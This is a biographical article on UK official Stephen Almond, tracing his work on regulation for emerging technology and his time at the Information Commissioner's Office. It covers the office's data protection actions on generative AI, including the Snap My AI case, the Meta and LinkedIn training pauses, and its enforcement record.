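# Stephen Almond: from UK technology policy to the Information Commissioner's Office, and after

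## Who is Stephen Almond, and what did he do before joining the ICO?

Stephen Almond is a British policy official who, since about 2017, has worked on how governments should make and apply rules for technologies that change faster than the law. He worked first in the UK's business department and then at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. In early 2021 he joined the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, where he rose to Executive Director for Regulatory Risk. He left in 2025 for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

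The best evidence for Almond's career before 2021 is the ICO's (2021) notice of his appointment, because a public body issued it and named his two previous employers in it. The notice has few dates, so most of the exact years come from The Org's *Stephen Almond*, an unsourced profile on a website that publishes organisation charts. His present title comes from *Stephen Almond*, a staff page published by his employer, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership.

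| Dates | Post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017, reportedly | Water policy posts, environment department | The Org |
| About 2017–2019 | Head of Strategy and Innovation, Better Regulation Executive, business department | Post and two-year length: ICO; years: The Org |
| About 2019–2020 | Fellow, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, World Economic Forum | Employer: ICO; years: The Org |
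| Early 2021–March 2023 | Director of Technology and Innovation, ICO | Appointment: ICO; end date: The Org |
| March 2023–2025 | Executive Director, Regulatory Risk, ICO | Post: Centre for Information Policy Leadership; start date: The Org |
| 2025 onwards | Vice President of Policy and Consulting, CIPL | Centre for Information Policy Leadership |

### The ICO and the UK GDPR

The ICO enforces the UK's laws on personal information and on public access to official records. In 2021 it listed among its responsibilities the Data Protection Act 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and separate regulations on environmental information and on electronic communications such as marketing calls. It takes complaints from the public, advises and audits organisations, and can fine them or order them to change what they do. Throughout Almond's time there,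 the law gave these powers to a single office-holder, the Information Commissioner, and the staff acted on the Commissioner's behalf.

The UK GDPR is the European Union's data protection law as the UK kept it after Brexit. It has no chapter on AI, but it applies to AI that uses personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, because it covers almost any automated handling of such data. For example, a bank that trains a model on past borrowers' records to score new applicants handles personal data during training and again whenever it scores an application. Each time, it needs a lawful ground, and it must tell people how it uses their data, treat them fairly and take no more data than the task requires. If the risk to people is high, it must assess that risk beforehand. During Almond's years at the ICO, Article 22 also restricted fully automated decisions with legal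 or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law does not cover a model that uses no data about people, such as one that predicts wear in a turbine from sensor readings.

### Statistics and water

Almond trained as a statistician. The Org and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership both list a bachelor's degree in business mathematics and statistics from the London School of Economics and a master's in applied statistics from Oxford, but give no dates for either degree.

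His first reported employer was the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, where he worked from 2010 to 2017. According to The Org, he ran economic regulation and sponsorship for the water industry and was also Deputy Head of Water Services. The trade website SecurityInformed also lists the deputy post in its profile of him, but this adds little support because both sites probably drew on a CV that he wrote. No government record of the water posts has been found, which is only weak evidence against them because departments' published staff lists generally name only the most senior officials.

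Households in England cannot choose their water company, so a regulator, Ofwat, limits what each regional monopoly may charge. The environment department sets the policy within which Ofwat works. The civil service calls overseeing such a public body "sponsorship". According to The Org, Almond led policy changes on resilience, competition and affordability. In those years Parliament passed the Water Act 2014, which gave Ofwat a duty to promote resilience and allowed businesses in England to choose who bills them for water. These subjects match his work, though neither profile site specifies what part, if any, he had in the Act.

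### The 2019 White Paper

He moved to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) in about 2017 to work in its Better Regulation Executive, which oversaw how government makes and reviews regulation. The evidence for this period is firmer. The ICO said that he spent two years as the unit's Head of Strategy and Innovation and led the team that developed a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy. The White Paper, BEIS's *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), does not name him, which is normal for a paper published under a minister's name. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the World Economic Forum's phrase for the simultaneous arrival of AI, gene editing, advanced robotics and other new technologies.

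The White Paper argued that new products appear faster than regulatory systems adapt, and that many of them cross the boundaries between regulators. As a result, it said, firms face unintended obstacles while the public relies on protections written for older technology. Much of the case rested on two survey figures: only 29% of businesses thought the government's approach to regulation helped new products reach the market efficiently, and 92% expected to suffer if regulators failed to keep up over the next two to three years. Both figures measure the opinions of businesses, which have a stake in the answer, rather than how many useful products the rules had held back.

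BEIS proposed to write more laws that set the results firms must achieve and let them choose the method, and to move technical detail into guidance and standards that officials can revise quickly. A new independent panel of experts, the Regulatory Horizons Council, would look out for coming technologies and advise ministers on which rules to reform first. Under an "innovation test", officials would have to consider how a law affects innovation when they draft and review it. The department also proposed a Regulation Navigator, an online guide to show firms which regulators they must deal with.

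Few of these were firm promises. The department committed to setting up the Council, but it would only pilot the innovation test, consult on the Navigator and "examine the case" for extending an existing fund for regulators.

### The Regulators' Pioneer Fund

That fund had begun the year before and built on the regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a firm tests a new product on real customers for a fixed period under a regulator's close supervision, often without having to meet every normal rule. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first in 2016. BEIS reported that 90% of the firms in its first year moved towards a wider launch. But the FCA had more than three times as many applicants as places, so some of that success may come from picking strong firms.

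The Regulators' Pioneer Fund paid other regulators to run their own experiments. The research company Kantar describes how it worked in its *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (round 1)* (2021), which the Better Regulation Executive commissioned. Regulators had about six weeks in the summer of 2018 to bid for grants of up to £1 million each from a pot of £10 million. Projects could run for six to eighteen months, and the government's innovation agency, Innovate UK, released money only after a quarterly report and any necessary audit. Innovate UK and the Executive chose 15 projects from 12 regulators. One was dropped when the energy regulator, Ofgem, decided that a new cap on energy prices had made its project less necessary. The grants for the other 14, listed in Kantar's companion volume of project descriptions (2021), total about £9.9 million.

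One grant of £723,000 went to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which must judge whether medical devices are safe, including those that run on AI. Companies need patient records to test new diagnostic algorithms, but they often can't get them because of confidentiality, and sometimes the right records do not exist. The agency worked with NHS Digital and two universities, using anonymised GP records to generate artificial patients whose symptoms, diagnoses and treatments follow the same patterns. A small group of developers then tested their algorithms on the artificial data. According to Kantar, the trials proved that such data can be used for validation, and the agency released two datasets, one on COVID-19 and one on cardiovascular disease. The ICO was one of the agency's advisers on the synthetic data and had its own grant of £536,000 for a hub to help other regulators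 with privacy questions. The ICO later made the hub permanent, so the fund had already built up innovation work at the ICO before Almond joined.

Across the whole fund, Kantar counted 15 new products, processes or services that had entered trials and none that had reached the market within the 18 months. The evaluators judged the fund "largely successful", but warned that regulators had supplied much of the data about themselves and that the method could not measure cause and effect. They found little evidence either way on consumer confidence. The government's continued funding is perhaps a better sign of how it valued the scheme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now runs the fund, announced the winners of a fourth round in October 2025 (DSIT, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4*, 2025).

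It is unclear how much of this was Almond's work. The Org says he designed the fund, while *Stephen Almond*, a speaker biography from The AI Summit London, credits him only with a part in its "roll-out". Either account fits the dates, since he was reportedly in the department throughout 2018. The official accounts credit the Better Regulation Executive as a unit, and the ICO did not mention the fund when it appointed him.

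### The World Economic Forum and its toolkit

His next job grew out of the same policy. Innogen's *Reforming the governance of technological innovation in the UK* records that the Business Secretary, Greg Clark, confirmed a partnership between the UK and the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco at Davos in January 2019. Almond became a Fellow of that centre later that year, according to The Org's dates.

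There is no known record that the department seconded him to the Forum, although he came straight from the unit behind the partnership and his project ran "in collaboration with the Government of the United Kingdom". The project's main publication lists him among its contributors as a Fellow of World Economic Forum LLC, while it lists a serving official, Jaee Samant, under the business department. The ICO also wrote that he joined it from the Forum.

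Biographies also differ on his role there. The International Association of Privacy Professionals writes in *Stephen Almond* that he founded the Forum's programme on regulatory innovation after "a decade of senior roles" in government. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership and The AI Summit London write that he "led" it. "Led" is safer because ministers and the Forum created the partnership, and the Forum had already published a paper on agile governance in 2018, although he may well have started the particular project. The "decade of senior roles" also looks overstated if he entered the civil service in 2010 and left for the Forum in 2019.

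The fellowship's main product was *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a toolkit for regulators that the World Economic Forum published in December 2020. It lists Almond and Kris Broekaert, the Forum's Government Affairs Lead, as lead authors and thanks 29 other contributors, including officials from about a dozen countries and policy staff from Facebook and IBM. In "agile regulation", regulators anticipate new technology, test rules in practice and revise them often. The name comes from software development, where teams release early and adjust as they learn.

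Almond and Broekaert begin with foresight, in which a regulator looks for innovations likely to arrive within a set period and estimates the value and possible harm of each. It checks the list with innovators, academics and civil society, then ranks the cases where changing the rules would matter most. Even a highly ranked case may not need new rules. If the regulator acts too early, it may write bad rules for a technology it does not yet understand, and if it waits too long, the harm may already have happened. Almond and Broekaert therefore recommend using guidance and voluntary standards at first and legislating once the technology matures.

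Like the White Paper, the toolkit favours rules that set goals over rules that dictate methods, but it acknowledges the drawbacks. Some firms lack the skill or motive to work out what a goal requires of them, and regulators can struggle to tell whether a firm has met it. Guidance partly addresses these problems. For AI, the toolkit gives the example of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which turns ethical principles into practices that companies can adopt and which the government updates as the technology changes.

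To support experiments, the World Economic Forum toolkit suggests advice services, supervised tests such as sandboxes, and competitions in which a regulator sets innovators a problem. The Pioneer Fund had paid for one such competition, in which the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 117 entries for tools to widen access to legal help and funded eight. The toolkit warns that exemptions from the normal rules need a time limit, or they give the chosen firms an unfair advantage.

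Data-driven regulation means writing rules as computer code and using data to direct inspections to where the risk is greatest. The FCA and the Bank of England used £332,000 from the Pioneer Fund to try writing rules as code, turning some of the reports that banks must file into instructions a machine could carry out. Under industry codes, companies agree standards among themselves. This can be quicker than legislation, and companies usually know their own technology better than the regulator, but the public needs some assurance that the standards don't serve only the companies.

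Regulators can work together on products that fall under several of them at once. A firm might get a single point of contact, as in Denmark, or several regulators might run a sandbox together. The FCA used another Pioneer Fund grant to study a shared sandbox. Kantar reported that the FCA found regulators with different legal duties could reach different conclusions about the same firm, and that smaller regulators lacked the staff for it. In December 2020, the UK and six other governments formed a group called Agile Nations to cooperate on new technologies.

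Almond and Broekaert declined to call the toolkit a guide to good practice because there was "too little evidence" of the effects of many of the schemes in it. Eleven months earlier, Samant and a fellow co-chair of the Forum's council on agile governance had already recommended foresight, goal-based rules, sandboxes, industry standards and closer work between regulators in *These 10 tips for tech regulators will drive innovation*. Almond helped turn these shared ideas into instructions that a regulator could follow.

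He restated them for an American audience in *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world*, an article published by Brookings, the Washington think tank. The Brookings fellow Landry Signé said in a podcast, *Proposals to meet global challenges in artificial intelligence and technology regulation*, that he had written the article with Stephen Almond. The transcript (Brookings, 2021) spells the name "Stephan", but there is little doubt that this is the same man, because Signé also contributed to the Forum toolkit and the article openly builds on research with the Forum.

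Signé and Almond gave more space to critics of sandboxes, quoting Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator: "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." They accepted that sandboxes need safeguards, and argued that a well-designed advice service can often reach more firms and do more good than an eye-catching sandbox. They also thought many regulators lacked the staff to run either, partly because the companies they oversee hire away the people who understand the technology.

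## How did he rise to Executive Director at the ICO, and on what terms?

The ICO announced Almond's appointment as Director of Technology and Innovation on 1 February 2021. An online profile lists his start date as January, so he may have begun shortly before the announcement.

He took over a directorate that already worked on AI. The ICO's notice introducing him listed the team's recent subjects as contact tracing for COVID-19, privacy-preserving machine learning, and a safer internet for young people. Two AI projects also predated him. Project ExplAIn dealt with how organisations should explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected, and the AI Auditing Framework was a method for checking AI systems against data protection law. The notice also advertised jobs in the directorate.

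Most of what the ICO said it wanted from Almond comes from one press quotation by Simon McDougall, its Deputy Commissioner for Regulatory Innovation and Technology. He called the department "central to ensuring information rights regulation keeps pace with technological advancements" and said that Almond's experience would be "invaluable". Almond's last two jobs had dealt with that problem, so the choice is easy to understand. The ICO described his task on its staff page, *Technology and Innovation Directorate*, as "engineering information rights into the fabric of new ideas, products and business models". This meant getting firms to deal with privacy while they were still designing a product, before there was anything for the ICO to investigate.

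McDougall was probably Almond's line manager, judging by their titles, but the ICO did not say so. McDougall had joined the ICO as Executive Director for Technology Policy and Innovation, an appointment that Credit Connect's *ICO appoints Executive Director for Technology Policy and Innovation* (2018) reported that August. So the ICO had a technology specialist among its top executives well before it promoted Almond to that level.

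### The promotion in early 2023

By January 2023 his title had expanded to Director of Technology, Innovation and Enterprise. According to the ICO's *Management Board minutes* (2023), he joined the 23 January meeting for a single item, a review of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the UK's data, competition, communications and financial regulators coordinate on digital matters. Board members asked whether the regulators' different legal duties would limit their cooperation, the same difficulty the FCA had met when it studied a shared sandbox.

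At the end of the meeting, Paul Arnold, the Deputy Chief Executive, said that proposals for a new structure at the top of the ICO would go to a committee the following week. The aim was to carry out ICO25, the strategic plan the ICO had launched in October 2022.

Almond was not yet one of the senior officials who ran the ICO day to day. The ICO's *Executive Team minutes* (2023) for 26 January do not list him, and no member's title that day covered the regulation of new technology. Rob Holtom was Executive Director for Data, Digital and Technology, but he seems to have been responsible for the ICO's own systems, since he later presented its monthly report on cyber security.

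The Executive Team welcomed Almond to his first meeting as a member on 16 March 2023, and the ICO's *Executive Team minutes* (2023) for that day list him as Executive Director, Regulatory Risk. His promotion therefore took effect between 26 January and 16 March. No known source gives the exact day, but in mid-December the Executive Team looked back on "the last nine months" of the role, which suggests mid-March.

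Four days after that first meeting, the Management Board welcomed him too. The ICO's *Management Board minutes* (2023) for 20 March call it his "first Board meeting", presumably his first as an executive, since he had presented to the Board in January. The Board gave the same welcome to Angela Balakrishnan, who had attended the January Executive Team meeting as Director of Corporate Communications and was now an Executive Director. Almond was therefore one of at least two directors promoted in a reshuffle.

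On 20 April, about a month after Almond took up his post, the Executive Team approved new structures for the rest of the ICO after consulting staff. Almond missed the meeting, and the ICO's *Executive Team (ET) minutes* (2023) for that day do not mention his post.

### What the new rank meant

The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023/24* (2024) shows the size of the step up by matching the ICO's grades to those of the senior civil service. Directors are equivalent to band 1, members of the Executive Team to band 2, and only the Commissioner to band 3. In a government department, band 1 is a deputy director and band 2 a director, so the ICO's titles sound about one step more senior than Whitehall titles at the same band. In March 2024 the ICO had 1,091 permanent staff, of whom thirty were directors and nine, including Almond, were at band 2.

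Almond's area of work changed less than his rank when he became Executive Director. A 2024 podcast page, *Stephen Almond (ICO)*, describes him in the executive post as leading the teams "charged with engineering information rights into the fabric of new ideas", almost the same words the ICO had used for his job as a director. Both descriptions are promotional and incomplete. The executive post also had some part in investigations, though its limits were unclear enough to worry his colleagues.

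Despite Almond's "Regulatory Risk" title, Louise Byers, the director responsible for planning, risk and governance, not Almond, looked after the ICO's list of its own corporate risks, such as running out of money or losing its computer systems.

Almond was a member of the Executive Team, which developed the ICO's plans and ran it from day to day, and he attended one other senior body. Arnold, the Deputy Chief Executive, chaired the team. According to the ICO's *Job Description and Person Specification* for Arnold's post, its holder also line-managed the team's members. Almond therefore probably reported to Arnold, although a later advert for Almond's post named the Commissioner as well.

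The Management Board set the ICO's strategic direction and held the Executive Team to account. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, chaired it, and in 2023/24 its other members were seven outside directors and three executives: Arnold and the two deputy commissioners, Stephen Bonner and Emily Keaney. The Board tried to reach consensus and otherwise decided by majority vote. But because the law gave the ICO's powers to the Commissioner alone, Edwards could overrule the majority, though he did not do so in 2023/24.

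Almond attended the Management Board but was not a member. He could contribute to its discussions but presumably had no vote. His temporary appointment was not the reason, because executives with ordinary contracts, such as the General Counsel, attended on the same terms. When the ICO advertised the permanent job, it again described the holder as an "attendee at Management Board".

### A trial, an interim post and a fixed term

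Almond was an Executive Director on unusual terms. The ICO normally gave members of the Executive Team permanent contracts with three months' notice, but it set up his post on an interim basis, as a trial, and gave him a fixed-term appointment. Short biographies usually leave out these terms. The podcast page and CIPL's press release on his next job, *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Announces Agreement with Stephen Almond to Join* (2025), both give his title without them.

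No known record shows how long the term was or whether he could have returned to his old post afterwards. It is also unclear how the ICO chose him. In its 2023/24 report, the ICO promised to fill the role permanently "through a full recruitment campaign", which suggests that it had not held one in 2023.

On 18 December 2023, the Executive Team decided the future of the post, but not whether Almond would keep it. He declared an interest as the current postholder and offered to leave the discussion at any point. His colleagues let him stay because they were discussing "the post rather than the postholder" and thought he would have useful insight into it.

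According to the ICO's *Executive Team (ET) minutes* (2023) for that day, members thought the trial had increased collaboration and brought extra expertise into their own discussions and the Board's. The main argument for a permanent post was that it would give the ICO dedicated expertise and make one executive responsible for "key technological matters (such as AI)".

The main worry was about silos, with teams failing to share their work. An executive for technology might break these down by coordinating the ICO's work on it, or might add another by moving that work into a separate directorate. The Executive Team concluded that the risk would exist with or without the post, and that the benefits of keeping the post would probably outweigh it. It had faced a similar problem in April, when it created an executive post for customer service and had to stress that serving customers well remained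 everyone's job.

Investigations were a more concrete difficulty, because Almond's directorate, Regulatory Supervision under Bonner, and Legal Services all had a claim on them, and it was not clear enough who was responsible for what. If a company's AI product appeared to break the law, for instance, all three might have a reason to be involved. The Executive Team left this to the "regulatory risk review project", a separate review of how the ICO intervenes when it finds a problem.

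Members also questioned the job title, because "Regulatory Risk" did not obviously cover emerging technology. They then agreed to make the post permanent, possibly under another name, and told Jen Green, the Executive Director for Strategy and Resources, to arrange for recruitment to start.

The minutes are good evidence of what the Executive Team decided but weaker evidence that the trial had worked. The team's members were judging their own arrangement with the postholder in the room, and the minutes contain no measure of success. Of the three executives whose teams shared investigations, only Almond attended. Bonner and the General Counsel, Claudia Berg, sent apologies and their private secretaries, and nothing suggests that either objected. The paper that Arnold presented might show how the options compared, but the ICO's agenda marks it as not for publication.

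### The recruitment

The decision changed the post immediately but not Almond's position. In its July 2024 annual report, the ICO still described him as filling the role on a fixed term and said it expected to appoint someone permanently during 2024/25.

A year later, the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024/25* (2025) listed an "Interim Executive Director (Regulatory Risk)" on the team throughout the year to March 2025. The post had been permanent since December 2023, so "interim" must have described the appointment of the person holding it.

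Other records from that year leave "interim" out of Almond's title, but this is no evidence that the ICO had confirmed him in the role. The organisation chart in the same annual report and the ICO's *Executive Team (ET) minutes* (2024) for 25 November both list him as Executive Director, while marking Tim Capel as Interim General Counsel. But the minutes had left "interim" out of Almond's title since his first meeting, even on the day in December 2023 when the Executive Team recorded that the role was interim.

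The recruitment took place more than a year after the Executive Team ordered it. Copies of the ICO's advert, *Executive Director* (2025), survive on two job sites. The Jobijoba copy gives a closing date of 23 February 2025 and lists the headhunters Odgers Berndtson as handling applications. The jobs247 copy is marked "Posted 3 Days Ago" with 22 days left to apply, which dates the posting to about 29 January.

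No known record explains the delay, but money may have played a part. At the same December 2023 meeting, the Executive Team stopped all recruitment that did not directly serve its agreed priorities while it waited for the government to review the fees that fund the ICO. The new funding arrangements came in during February 2025, the month the advert closed. But a post responsible for AI should have counted as a priority, so the freeze alone does not explain the thirteen-month wait.

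The new title was Executive Director, Regulatory Risk and Innovation, which dealt with the complaint that the old one left out emerging technology. The holder would lead work ranging from "influencing the global development and adoption of AI" to the advertising models that track people online. They would oversee specialists in policy, law and technology, and run the ICO's regulatory sandbox and Innovation Advice service. They would also represent the ICO in the media, before parliamentary committees and "in the legal system". Applicants needed a significant record of "delivering innovation which supports growth of the digital economy", and those who were not already experts in data protection law had to show that they could become so.

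The 2025 job advert is the fullest public description of the role, but it shows what the ICO wanted then and may not match everything Almond had been doing since 2023. It offered a salary of £116,155 to £141,007, with possible progression to £165,858. Almond's own pay, which may have differed, is not public because the ICO published individual salaries only for members of its Management Board.

On 18 July 2025, Figueiredo (2025) reported in *UK privacy regulator hires Google senior director amid executive turnover* that William Malcolm of Google would replace Almond, under the title in the advert. No public record shows whether Almond applied for the permanent post. The Executive Team's published agendas from January 2024 to June 2026 have no item on the recruitment. The ICO has not published a list of candidates, but employers rarely do.

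## What did he do and say about AI at the ICO?

Almond's main public position was that data protection law already governed much of AI. He set this out on 3 April 2023 in an ICO blog post, *Generative AI* (2023). Generative AI means models that produce new text, images or other content, such as those behind ChatGPT. The week before, almost two thousand academics and technology experts had signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium. Almond did not argue for or against one. He wrote that although the technology was new, "the principles of data protection law remain the same", and listed eight questions that anyone developing or using it with personal data had to answer. He said the ICO would ask firms the same questions and act against those that broke the law.

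Euronews (2023) credited the post to Almond, and the ICO later did the same in a formal decision. The page for Almond's 2024 interview on the Masters of Privacy podcast, *Stephen Almond (ICO)*, opens with a better-known version of the argument, "There is a UK AI Regulation - It is called the UK GDPR", which it credits to John Edwards, the Commissioner. The episode's title calls data protection law "a primary tool to ensure AI governance", which fits what Almond wrote elsewhere, though the wording may be the host's.

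### The duties behind the position

The UK GDPR gives an organisation six grounds for using personal data. One is consent, where people opt in beforehand. Another is "legitimate interests", where nobody has to agree but the organisation must pass a three-part test: its purpose is legitimate, it needs the data for that purpose, and people's interests do not outweigh that purpose. People can in practice opt out by objecting, since the organisation must then normally stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

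The risk assessment required before any high-risk use is called a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 35, the organisation must describe what it will do with the data, judge whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the Commissioner before going ahead.

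Almond's post told developers to publish information about how they use personal data and to tell the people concerned directly, unless that would take disproportionate effort. People need to know about this use before they can exercise their right to object to it.

On 15 June 2023, Almond was due to make the same case at Politico's Global Tech Day. The ICO's *Don’t be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023) set out his remarks in advance. He warned that businesses had "no excuse for ignoring risks to people's rights and freedoms" before a launch. He said a chatbot for a cinema's customers raises different questions from one for a sexual health clinic, even if both run on the same model. A firm therefore had to assess its own use rather than rely on its supplier's general assurances.

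The ICO said in its headline that it was reviewing key businesses' use of generative AI, but it did not name the businesses in the release. The ICO's *Generative AI* (2023), a set of slides for data protection staff from that November, listed Almond's blog post and the June warning among the ICO's main responses to the technology, and by then the ICO also had an open case.

### Snap's chatbot

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after Snap opened the chatbot to all its UK users.

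The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows how staff used Almond's post. After the meeting, they informally asked Snap to answer his eight questions, and in May they also asked for its impact assessment. Snap called the assessment a "live document", declined to share it and offered to answer the questions first. On 19 May, the Commissioner formally demanded every version of the assessment. The questions let the ICO start discussions quickly, but it needed its legal powers to get the assessment.

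Snap eventually handed over four versions. In each, Snap rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high and marked it "accepted", yet it had not consulted the Commissioner. The ICO opened an investigation in June, and on 6 October the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice. He provisionally concluded that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of targeting teenagers with marketing or of handling sensitive data on a large scale. His proposed order would have stopped Snap using UK users' data for My AI until he confirmed in writing that a new assessment met the law.

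Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. A senior executive said the team had judged the risk to teenagers to be medium but recorded it as high by mistake. The Commissioner noted that an error of this importance had gone uncorrected through four versions of a process Snap called rigorous, but he accepted the explanation. On 21 May 2024, he closed the case without an order or a fine.

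Almond signed the decision, but its findings are all in the Commissioner's name, so the signature does not show how much he decided himself. In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), he called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" and said that the ICO would use all its powers, including fines.

The case did lead Snap to write a much fuller assessment and, in December 2023, to revise the notice that people see when they first use the chatbot. By February 2024, Snap had also given parents a way to switch off My AI on a teenager's account. But the law requires an assessment before launch, and the one that satisfied the Commissioner came almost nine months after it. He made no finding on whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. Contrary to what Almond wanted, another company could reasonably have concluded that it might launch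 first, fix its paperwork under pressure and pay no fine.

### Meta and LinkedIn

In 2024 Meta planned to train generative AI on UK users' Facebook and Instagram data. The ICO asked it to pause. In the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (14 June 2024), Almond said he was pleased that Meta had agreed.

The pause lasted about three months. Meta made it simpler for users to object, gave them longer to do so and announced that it would go ahead. It relied on legitimate interests and used only adults' accounts, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Meta pushes forward using personal data for AI training*. On 13 September, Almond described the changes in an ICO statement (2024) and added that the ICO "has not provided regulatory approval for the processing". Meta would have to show that it complied, and the ICO would monitor it.

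The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, had complained about the plan in July and wanted a formal investigation. The ICO's Head of Public Affairs, O’Callaghan (2024), replied in *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI* that Meta's earlier changes made the ICO "confident in our ongoing regulatory approach". The group was not persuaded, and complained in *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* that Meta had hidden the way to opt out behind one linked word in a 166-word notification, and that the ICO would not explain why Meta did not need consent. It also wrote that the ICO had publicly declared itself satisfied with the changes, which goes further than Almond's statement. The difference probably mattered little to users, since the ICO let the training proceed and closed the complaint.

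The next case was LinkedIn, whose privacy policy, in effect from 18 September 2024, revealed that it was training AI on users' data without asking for their explicit consent, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. Two days later, in the ICO's *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), Almond welcomed LinkedIn's confirmation that it had suspended this training on UK users' data after the ICO raised concerns. The suspension lasted about a year. On 23 September 2025, an unnamed ICO spokesperson announced that LinkedIn would resume training after making much the same changes as Meta had, giving users clearer information, a simpler way to opt out and more time to do so.

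Almond's statement about LinkedIn repeats a sentence from his June statement about Meta, that the public must be able to trust companies to respect their privacy "from the outset". Press offices often reuse wording like this, so the quotations are good evidence of the ICO's position and of his role as its spokesman, but weaker evidence of what he personally thought or did in the negotiations.

### The generative AI consultation

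A company can notify Facebook and LinkedIn users through their accounts, but a developer usually has no such way to reach people whose data it copies from the open web, a practice known as web scraping. Web scraping was the first subject of a five-part consultation that the ICO opened on 15 January 2024, according to its announcement, *Information Commissioner’s Office launches consultation series on generative AI* (2024). Compliance Week quoted Almond as saying at the launch that responses would help the ICO give industry "certainty regarding its obligations".

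The ICO received answers from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. It had initially thought that legitimate interests was the only realistic legal ground for training on scraped data, and that most developers probably needed such data. Technology companies agreed that they could not get enough data any other way, but many respondents from the creative industries said developers could license it from publishers.

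In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), the ICO kept legitimate interests as the only available ground but became stricter about whether scraping was necessary. Developers would have to show why other ways of collecting data were unsuitable. They would also struggle with the last part of the test, which weighs their interests against other people's, if those people did not know about the scraping and so could not exercise their rights. The ICO rejected the argument that the law does not cover personal data a developer collects incidentally, and said there is no "AI exemption". Scraping that breaches copyright is also unlawful under data protection law, but the ICO would not decide whether copyright had been breached, which limited Almond's position.

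Almond presented the results on 12 December in an ICO post under his byline, *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people* (2024). He reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, and ended by warning, "We will now focus our attention on organisations that are not doing enough." The consultation produced a policy statement and a promise to update guidance, but no ruling on any developer's practices.

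### Google and fingerprinting

A week later, Almond was much blunter about a matter outside AI. On 18 December 2024, Google told organisations using its advertising products that from 16 February 2025 it would no longer prohibit fingerprinting, which combines details of a device's hardware and software to identify the device and its user. People can delete cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, but they cannot easily wipe a fingerprint.

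The ICO's *Our response to Google’s policy change on fingerprinting* (2024), also under Almond's byline, called the change "irresponsible" and quoted Google's 2019 statement that fingerprinting "subverts user choice and is wrong". He wrote that businesses did not have "free rein" and would have to meet a high bar on consent and transparency. The ICO published draft guidance the same day. Decision Marketing's *Storm erupts over new Google advertising tracking tool* printed a defence, apparently from Google, that promised to help businesses "while meeting user expectations for privacy".

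Google is not known to have withdrawn the change. The ICO was perhaps in a weaker position than it had been with Meta or LinkedIn, because Google was lifting a ban that applied to its customers. Much of the duty to comply fell on those customers, so the ICO could not settle the matter by persuading one company to pause a project.

### Working with other regulators

Almond usually followed his warnings with an offer of help. When the government published its AI Action Plan in January 2025, the ICO's *Statement in response to AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted him welcoming the plan to speed up the use of AI and recommending the ICO's sandbox and the AI and Digital Hub. The Hub, a service of the regulators' joint forum, the DRCF, gave innovators advice from several regulators at once. He had announced in his April 2023 post that the DRCF was piloting such joint advice. The Hub closely resembled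 the single point of contact that his World Economic Forum toolkit on agile regulation had recommended.

AI gives regulators a reason to cooperate. Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, pointed out in a speech to privacy professionals that it can raise privacy, equality, online safety, consumer protection and competition issues all at once. For example, a lender's scoring model might use data unlawfully and discriminate.

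Almond did not run the DRCF. The AI Summit London says he led the ICO's teams "including through" it, but the wording is almost the same as the podcast page's, so both probably used a biography that he or the ICO supplied. The strongest evidence of his involvement is the DRCF review he took to the ICO's Management Board in January 2023. The known records do not show which DRCF projects he started or what he persuaded the other regulators to do.

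### Did the ICO enforce too little?

In all these cases the ICO relied mainly on guidance, public warnings and private negotiation. Its critics thought it relied on these far too often, and not only on AI.

The Open Rights Group's *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi, 2024) counted only four data protection fines on private organisations in 2023/24. It blamed adverse court rulings, difficulty in understanding new technology and too much attention to "assurance" work, among other things. It called for the ICO to temporarily ban high-risk technologies, possibly including frontier AI models trained on UK citizens' data, until their developers proved compliance. It also called for a legal duty on developers of those models to tell the ICO where their training data came from. In December 2024, Almond was still asking developers to be more open.

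David Erdos, a Cambridge law professor, found a steeper decline the following year. These are the figures that Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, took from the ICO's annual reports:

| UK GDPR enforcement | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 285 | 43 |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 |
| Fines | 3, totalling £13 million | 2, totalling £3.8 million |
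| Complaints with no response within 90 days | About 15% | 70% |

The ICO issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices in 2024/25. Erdos noted that Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. The comparison is rough, partly because Germany has separate authorities for its states, but structural differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

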